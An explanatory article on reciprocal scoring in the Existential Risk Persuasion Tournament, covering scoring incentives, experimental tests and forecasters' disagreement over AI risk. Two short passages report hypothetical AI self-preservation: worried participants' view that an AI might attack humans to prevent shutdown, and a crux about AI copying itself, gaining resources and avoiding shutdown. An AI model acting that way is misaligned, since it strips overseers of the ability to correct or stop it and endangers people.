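# Predicting other forecasters: reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

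## Why did the tournament ask forecasters to predict one another?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on existential risk and related fields. They estimated how likely various threats were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by dates as late as 2100. They also predicted what the other participants would say, and on the long-run questions the organisers scored them on those predictions. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, forecasters do well when their predictions are close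 to the median forecast of another group.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the institute's research director. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the main risks in *The Precipice*, and some people were saying that they had seen a catastrophe like COVID-19 coming. Karger and Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group of people, but they could find no systematic survey that had asked such a group the same questions about all these risks. They could run one themselves, but it would be harder to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

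### Scoring a forecast against events

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, forecasters predict events that will soon be settled, such as who will win a foreign election or whether protests will break out in a certain country. Once the outcome is known, the organisers give each forecaster a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses.

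Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. For example, someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, but a worse score of 0.20 if they report 100%, perhaps to sound decisive.

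None of this helps with a question about 2100. The score would arrive too late to reward anyone for working hard on the answer, and too late to tell a policymaker which forecasters to listen to. Nor could the forecasters learn from their mistakes. (With extinction there is the further difficulty that nobody would be around to collect on a correct "yes".)

### The proposal to score forecasts against forecasts

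Three months before the tournament opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed "shadowing" as a way to give forecasters feedback without waiting years. Whenever organisers asked a question that would take years to resolve, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, they would also ask each team to predict another team's median answer. The second question resolves as soon as the other team submits its forecasts, so feedback comes within days.

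Skill at predicting other forecasters does not obviously carry over to predicting pandemics. The hope is that a forecaster who cannot confer with the other team, and who knows it to be careful and accurate, has no better way to guess its answer than to work out the right one, though this holds only under certain conditions. Karger and colleagues' design therefore randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and has each team predict the other's answers.

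They distinguished two standards for measuring forecasts. A gold-standard measure compares a forecast with what happened. This is rigorous, but questions that resolve within a year or two may have little to do with human survival. A silver-standard measure compares a forecast with what other forecasters said, and so captures intersubjective accuracy, a person's skill at predicting other people's judgments. It can be applied to the questions people care about most, and even to questions that no event will ever settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it at once.

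Karger and colleagues thought the silver standard needed justification. They conceded that predicting opinions feels less solid than predicting outcomes, and that two teams may agree only because they share a misconception. They would credit an intersubjective measure only if it reduced the noise in people's estimates, reduced systematic bias, and helped to predict objective indicators of the truth. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a group can settle on a steady, well-argued number and still be wrong.

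Organisers can ask forecasters to predict one another's answers to short-run questions as well as long-run ones, then check whether the people who predicted other forecasters well also predicted events well. Karger and colleagues had already found in a 2021 experiment that accuracy on the two tasks was correlated over short periods, but they said they did not know how quickly the link would fade over longer ones.

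Karger and colleagues guessed that accuracy would fall more slowly over long horizons with reciprocal scoring than with ordinary scoring. Tetlock had found in earlier work that accuracy fell fastest among experts committed to one big theory who were making five-year forecasts inside their own field. He attributed this to slow feedback, which left them free to follow the theory to any conclusion. If so, people who expect a score next week should be more careful, even when the subject is decades away. Karger and colleagues modelled long-run accuracy as short-run accuracy multiplied by d to the power of the square root of the number of years, with d at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. On those figures, a forecast 25 years out keeps about 24% of its short-run accuracy under ordinary scoring and 59% under reciprocal scoring. The gap comes entirely from the two values of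 d, which were hypotheses reflecting what the researchers hoped to find.

A separate worry was that the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their scores are 0.9801 and 0.9998, although the second forecaster thought it a hundred times less likely. Karger and colleagues preferred a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under that rule the two forecasters score −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who had said zero scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset.

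Some researchers would go further and penalize underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating is so much worse. Karger and colleagues disagreed. They argued that policymakers should weigh the stakes after the forecasts are in, because building the stakes into the score would give forecasters an incentive to report something other than what they believe.

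### Who took part and what they did

Tetlock's team recruited participants in the spring of 2022, under the tournament's earlier name. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered some forecasting training and between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Ten people who completed the application survey would also win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who answered certain forecasting questions well. The call appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where worry about existential risk is common, which is one reason the experts may not be typical of their fields.

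Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, gives the final numbers as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who did the same for the AI questions, reverses the numbers, but that must be a slip, because the tables in Hadshar's post list 88 superforecasters answering those questions. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Experts also answered questions outside their own subject, so the institute reports separately on "domain experts", those forecasting in their own field.

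The superforecasters had earned the title in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Nobody had tested them on questions that take decades to resolve, or tested them much on technical subjects such as AI. Alongside the tournament, the institute also surveyed college graduates on a subset of the same questions.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments, and everyone could revise again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own one last time.

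Participants gave written reasons as well as numbers throughout, producing more than five million words. Each team also kept a wiki, which had to explain the strongest case for the team's median forecast, the case for any higher or lower forecasts that members found plausible, and any remaining disagreements. Some participants found this slow. In the comments under the institute's announcement of the results, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for a reply from teammates, who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

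Everyone had to answer the central questions about risk, with forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000. Karger said that the team spent perhaps six months on wording, and that a participant might get three pages on what an AI-caused catastrophe meant. This detail mattered because he had found that the existing literature used "risk from AI" for everything from public annoyance to human extinction, and it isn't useful to compare forecasts of such different things.

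The main tournament had a large gap because the organisers left out questions about catastrophic pathogens. The institute's funders worried that such questions might give dangerous people ideas, so the organisers put them in a separate survey afterwards, where participants answered once and did not debate.

Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Participants could answer more if they liked, and some answered all 45. Because there were so many questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on any one of them for the team to track how opinion changed, which Karger considers a flaw of the project.

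The format in which a question asks for a number can matter as much as its wording. A reader of the full report commented under the announcement that the public's estimates of the chance of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee was giving an opinion, not reporting a test.

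### Three numbers and a prize

For each question with a date after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. For example, a participant might put a risk at 2% but expect a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts. If the actual medians were 1% and 3%, the participant's predictions would be off by half a percentage point for the superforecasters and one point for the experts. Closer predictions earned a higher reciprocal score.

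This departs from the March proposal in two ways. First, Karger and colleagues had wanted forecasters to predict people with a record of accuracy, but in the XPT only the superforecasters had one. Half of the task was to predict experts whose accuracy nobody had measured. Second, as Hadshar describes it, the score depends only on the two predictions about other people, so the participant's own forecast, 2% in the example, does not affect it. A participant could frankly report an eccentric view of the risk and still score well by knowing that others did not share it.

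In *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the first sign-up form, Tetlock's team announced that participants would compete on the persuasiveness of their reasons as well as on accuracy. A prize for persuasion alone might go to whoever argues best for a falsehood, so the March proposal included a formula to prevent that. The formula takes each reader's squared error before reading an argument, subtracts the squared error afterwards, and averages the differences over all readers. If an argument moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, its author gains 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If the event does not happen, the author loses 0.16.

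But the formula needs an outcome, and the outcomes for 2100 are not yet known, so the tournament again used predictions of other forecasters instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023) describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants accurately. The organisers call these skills possible early indicators of who is reliable over the long run, and say they are still testing them.

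Karger and colleagues had set that test for the silver standard, and its timing depends on when the tournament's questions resolve. The organisers plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up on the first results, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The next group resolves in 2030.

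## When does predicting others reward an honest forecast?

The original form of reciprocal scoring was simpler than the one the XPT used. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster submits one number per question, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance between that number and the other team's median grows. If the other team's median is 10%, a forecast of 14% has four times the squared error of a forecast of 12%.

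That one number is both the forecaster's answer to the question and a guess at the other team's forecast. Because the organisers want the answer but pay for an accurate guess, the method produces honest forecasts only when the two are the same.

This worry dates back at least to 1936, when the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average of all readers' choices. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Karger and colleagues name Keynes's contest as a forerunner of their method.

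### Three ways to agree

Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can put down 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. They cannot confer, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number.

This game has three obvious equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own answer. All three players can say 0, all can say 100 million, or all can say 500 million. The prize is the same in each case, and saying 0 takes the least work. The organiser can't penalise answers given without effort, because the organiser doesn't know the right answer.

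Karger and colleagues get rid of the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game is like this, and everyone expects people who work hard on the question to reach the same figure. An answer of 0 or 100 million can then never win, because at least one person will say 500 million. Bob and Charlie don't need to know who the diligent forecaster is, and the argument works just as well with a million players. (Strictly speaking, Bob and Charlie could still both say 0 and win nothing, since neither could win by switching alone, but all they would gain is a free afternoon.)

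However, the argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize, while in practice the method pays by distance from a median. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say 0 and the twelfth says 500 million, the median is still 0, so the other team does best by saying 0 too. One diligent forecaster is enough to make honesty pay in the example, but in a real tournament people need to believe that most of the other team is diligent. Karger and colleagues expected payment by distance to draw out more effort than the all-or-nothing prize. They may be right, but this is a guess about behaviour that their proof does not cover.

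### The best number to report

They also give a formal model, which they adapted from work by the economists David Myatt and Chris Wallace. A forecaster's utility is

U = −a(f − t)² − p(f − m)² − C(e)

where f is the forecast submitted, t is the true value and m is the average of everyone's forecasts. (The studies used the median, so that a few wild answers would not matter.) The weight a is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake, and p is the size of the prize for being close to the others. The forecaster's effort is e, and C(e) is the cost of that effort, which climbs more and more steeply. In return for the effort, the forecaster gets an estimate drawn from a normal distribution centred on the truth, with variance 1/e, so more work means a more precise estimate.

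By the time forecasters choose f, they have already spent the effort. They know neither t nor m, so they have to use their expectations, E[t] and E[m]. Differentiating expected utility with respect to f and setting the result to zero gives

a(f − E[t]) + p(f − E[m]) = 0

and therefore

f = (a E[t] + p E[m]) / (a + p)

The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster expects others to say. (The 2021 paper leaves out the divisor, a + p, but Karger and colleagues restored it in their March 2022 proposal.)

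Now suppose the forecaster thinks that the others' estimates are also unbiased, meaning that they centre on the truth. The forecaster's best guess about the others' average, E[m], then equals the forecaster's best guess about the truth, E[t]. The formula reduces to f = E[t], so an honest forecast is best however large the prize is. A larger prize only makes careful work more worthwhile, which is what the organisers want.

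The scoring stops rewarding an honest forecast when a forecaster expects the others' median to differ from her own estimate. Suppose Anna believes a risk is 3% but expects the others' median to be 0.4%. If a is 1 and p is 3, her best report is (1 × 3% + 3 × 0.4%) / 4 = 1.05%, about a third of what she believes. Anyone reading the results would think she believes 1.05%. The distortion comes only from her expecting the others to disagree with her, so it doesn't matter who is right about the risk.

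Raising the prize makes this worse. If p is 9 instead of 3, Anna reports 0.66%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage more effort. That is good advice when forecasters trust one another's judgement, but otherwise larger prizes move their reports further from their beliefs.

### Bias, secrets and collusion

The proposed remedy for expected bias is to recruit only people with strong records, who have less reason to expect silly answers from one another. But the forecasters also need to know that the others are good, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* in November 2021. If a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will correctly predict that the others will give a weak answer, and everyone will end up giving it. He joked that Tetlock had written all those books and tweets about superforecasters to create the common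 knowledge that the method needs.

Private information is a problem even among excellent forecasters. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. It changes her own estimate, but she doesn't expect it to change the other team's, so she scores best by ignoring it. They propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

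That figure is optimistic. With teams of a dozen, the size Karger and colleagues used in their study, the chance that everyone misses the article is 28%. Teammates' chances of finding it are also unlikely to be independent, since an article that is hard for one person to find is probably hard for the others. And anyone who finds it still has to persuade enough of the team to move the median.

The same difficulty affects output agreement, a simpler kind of scheme that rewards people for giving matching answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, gives the example of a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Lehmann thinks reciprocal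 scoring gives people more reason to reveal what they know than output agreement does, because a group's median tends to be more accurate than any one member's answer.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that prove more common than predicted. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer usually has the best expected score. In its original form, though, the method needs many respondents, a fixed list of possible answers and people who start from the same beliefs. According to Lehmann, it also has dishonest equilibria in which respondents score at least as well as in the honest one.

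Friends on opposite teams could also cheat by agreeing on a number in advance. Karger and colleagues propose making it harder to find out who is on which team, monitoring how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams, perhaps scoring each person against randomly chosen members of the others. They would also require everyone to contribute visibly to their team's discussions, to discourage laziness. Astral Codex Ten doubted that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but added that people can cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments manage despite it.

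### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In Study 1, 1,284 people from the survey platform Prolific answered ten questions in early June 2021 about what would happen on June 30, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave a central estimate and four other numbers to show their uncertainty. They thought the true value had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

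The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal scoring group, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The researchers also gave the questions to 17 superforecasters.

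The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where lower is better and 0 is the control group's mean. (The control group's median is below 0 because a few terrible forecasts raise the mean.)

| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error of all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
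| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40 for the difference) and clearly better than no scoring (p = 0.001). Brier scoring did better than reciprocal scoring on the secondary measure, which used all five numbers (p = 0.03).

The secondary result may be weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems. The measure adds up the squared distance of all five numbers from the outcome, so it favours people who give narrow ranges. The Brier group was told in the instructions that a narrower range could score better, while the reciprocal scoring group had to match the superforecasters' ranges. The Brier group's median answers gave a narrower range than the reciprocal scoring group's on eight of the ten questions and a range of the same width on the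 other two.

A more serious problem is that Study 1 did not test the two-team method. As Lehmann points out, participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters, not one another. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, and much closer than they were, which would give them a stronger reason to be honest than if they were predicting people like themselves. The researchers also scored the superforecasters against the real outcomes, which gave the panel an incentive to be accurate that no panel can have on a question about 2100.

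The instructions may also have helped, because they told the reciprocal scoring group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann finds that telling people that honesty is in their interest, without explaining the scoring, reliably makes their answers more accurate. Some of the benefit in Study 1 could therefore have come from the advice rather than the payment rule, and the experiment had no group that could separate the two.

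Lehmann cites one other encouraging result, from an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. People scored against a combination of others' forecasts did about as well as those scored with the Brier rule. Still, Lehmann considers the evidence for all these methods too thin to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business.

### A test on questions without answers

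In Study 2, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's forecasts. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. Nobody can check most of these forecasts, because the country could follow only one course.

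The two teams largely agreed on how the policies ranked by expected lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings. Both expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000.

The forecasts that could be checked were mostly far off. The forecasters' median forecast for American deaths in 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 and gave a 95% chance that the total would be below 300,000, but the count had already reached 317,000 by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right even though the totals were wrong, but the agreement between the teams is not much evidence that it is, because they had read many of the same models and news stories.

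Later research gives the ranking mixed support. Karger and colleagues point to a study of European regions which also found that banning only large gatherings did little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they described was stricter than most real ones.

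On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the forecasts with the paper he considered best on the subject and found that both ranked the policies in roughly the same order. But he said even a perfect match wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and copied its results. He was excited about reciprocal scoring overall, but thought it was less obviously free of bias than a prediction market, so people who distrust experts would have the same reasons to distrust these forecasters.

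The researchers also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had reported exactly what they believed. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even when they might have thought it wrong. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three had thought they knew something it didn't. The model predicts these problems, and they arose even though forecasters of this kind were supposed to prevent them. A 15% adjustment is small compared with Anna's, but the two teams had similar backgrounds and little reason to expect a large disagreement.

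### Separate answers in the XPT

The XPT brought together groups that did have reason to expect one. But it scored only people's predictions of what others would forecast, so Anna could have reported her full 3% there without lowering her score.

The drawback is that Anna earns nothing directly from her own forecast of a distant event. In the model, the prize no longer depends on f, which leaves −a(f − t)² − C(e). Her best report is now what she believes, but her only reason to work on it is that she cares about the answer. Hadshar nevertheless describes the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised. The Forecasting Research Institute's bonuses for persuasive rationales also depended on predicting others well. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* linked pay to accuracy but didn't explain how anyone would measure it on questions about 2100.

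How much this matters depends on whether the greater danger is dishonesty or lack of effort. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people saw a signal and earned money when their reports matched other people's in certain ways. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports, while a group paid a flat amount was more truthful. But telling the truth took no effort in that game. In Study 1, where a good answer took some research, the people with no reward for accuracy did worst.

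XPT participants were probably more diligent than that control group. They spent months on the questions and had to defend their forecasts to teammates, and what they read to predict others would also have informed their own views. But these incentives were indirect, and a participant could get a good reciprocal score by learning what the others thought without working out who was right.

The XPT's pair of questions resembles the Bayesian truth serum's, but Prelec's method uses both answers to calculate the reward. In their March 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues expected some teams to wonder why they were answering two versions of the same question. The two versions are equivalent for forecasters who trust each other's judgement, because their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the median, but not for a participant who thinks the other group is badly wrong.

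## What did the tournament show about the disagreement over AI risk?

The XPT's two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, while the AI experts' median was 12%. For extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

Hadshar notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022. That was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are not current estimates.

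The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that experts from all fields put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. (Elsewhere in the interview he gives 6% and 1% for extinction from AI alone, which seems to be a slip.) The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

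Individuals differed far more than the medians suggest. The middle 90% of answers on extinction from AI ranged from about 0.0001% to 37%, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

Most of the disagreement between the groups was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts 25%. These percentages are only approximate because the figures are medians, but they look fairly close.

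In the teams' written summaries, sceptics doubted that AI would keep improving without new breakthroughs, and expected people to regulate it, keep it away from critical systems and fight back if it became dangerous. They also argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing the millions of people who live in very remote places. More worried participants replied that people would hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently. They thought an AI might act against humans to prevent a shutdown, perhaps with biological or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

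The two groups gave different probabilities but mostly agreed on priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was when the organisers asked participants to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

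The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A broader group of AI researchers might have given lower estimates of AI risk.

### The best predictors were less worried

Participants had also predicted both groups' medians, and the institute ranked the members of each group by how close their predictions were. The best-scoring fifth of each group gave lower forecasts of AI risk than the group as a whole.

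| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

The two groups' best predictors were also closer to each other than the groups were overall. On extinction, the experts' median forecast was eight times the superforecasters', but less than three times when comparing only the best-scoring fifth of each group. But that fifth included only five experts, so their median is one person's answer, and one different recruit could have changed it a good deal.

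The pattern extended beyond the best-scoring fifths. Hadshar reports that within each group, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk.

A later finding helps to explain this result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This looks like projection, the tendency to assume that other people's views are closer to one's own than they are. Reciprocal scoring penalizes such errors, so worried participants who made them would have ranked lower.

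### Four months without agreement

The organisers offered rewards for good arguments, and participants discussed the questions for four months, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues consider two accounts of the participants. The first is that they were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities according to how well new evidence fits each possibility. Bayesians should also treat an informed opponent's opinion as evidence, so it would be odd for months of contact to change their views so little.

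On the second account, participants had limited time and attention and mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. They were less prone to this when a question would resolve soon, because they might make an embarrassing mistake, but that prospect mattered much less for questions that resolve in 2100. Karger and colleagues think the second account fits better because the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and overestimated how much others agreed with them.

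The difference between short and long range is weak evidence for this, since it also has a simpler explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024, however open-minded they are. The overestimates are better evidence, because they are mistakes about something the researchers could check. Even so, some projection is reasonable: a person's own conclusion is a clue to what other people will conclude from the same facts. And if remote feedback lets people believe what they like about 2100, that applies to sceptics as well. (Neither side could point to a better record afterwards, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.)

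Participants who later discussed the tournament online gave more mundane reasons. One said people had already been working for months by the time superforecasters and experts met, and posting in the forum was optional at that stage. The same participant thought bias on both sides mattered more than fatigue, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Dropout, which was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, may have made things worse.

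Some participants also complained about how little the other side knew. One superforecaster who thought AI would be very powerful this century said many others saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to disappointment before. This participant could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might be different, and thought spreading the discussion over 59 questions had left too little time for the central ones. A more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. These are a few people's recollections, but they make it hard to treat the four months as a clean test of whether argument can change minds.

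### Timing explains part of the gap

The experts may have been more worried because they expected advanced AI sooner. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly.

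With the assumption, the median was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 AI experts. The same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction in the tournament, without the assumption. The assumption reduced the ratio between the experts' median and the superforecasters' from about nine to six. If the two groups had agreed about the danger of AGI and differed only about when it would arrive, the assumption should have closed the gap.

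Suppose, to simplify, that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrived by 2070. Then

P(AI extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070)

Dividing the medians implies a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. The ninefold gap in risk is therefore a difference of about 1.5 times over whether AGI arrives by 2070, multiplied by a sixfold difference over how dangerous it would be.

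But the split depends on the definition of advanced AI. The survey also asked about "transformative AI", meaning a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. Assuming transformative AI, the medians were 1% and 3%, and the same calculation attributes a factor of 3 to timing and a factor of 3 to danger. Both splits are approximate, because medians don't multiply neatly and the survey asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. But on both definitions, a good part of the disagreement remains after everyone assumes the same date.

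The two groups' forecasts were closer in relative terms over longer periods. The experts' median for AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. When the survey assumed AGI by 2070 and moved the deadline for extinction to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

### A second attempt to find the source

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Hadshar and six colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

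The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, this time with video calls as well as written discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so argument did not account for all of the fall.

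The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez that he had no evidence that 1,000 hours would have worked where 50 to 100 had failed. This weakens the participants' complaints about the XPT's format, but the organisers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

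The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Weighted by that chance, the increase was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

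Karger was disappointed because he had hoped short-run disagreements would explain the long-run one. Instead, the groups differed about the more distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

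The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The two groups were much closer on this question than on the one about 2100, though partly because it covered more outcomes as well as more time. Many sceptics did not think of themselves as unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

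The researchers also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Such differences should also affect forecasts on other subjects, and in the XPT they did. People who thought one risk was high tended to think others were too, and the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction was about seven times the superforecasters', close to the ratio for AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from new biotechnology, and the estimate based on the experts' forecasts was 140 times higher than the one based on the superforecasters'.

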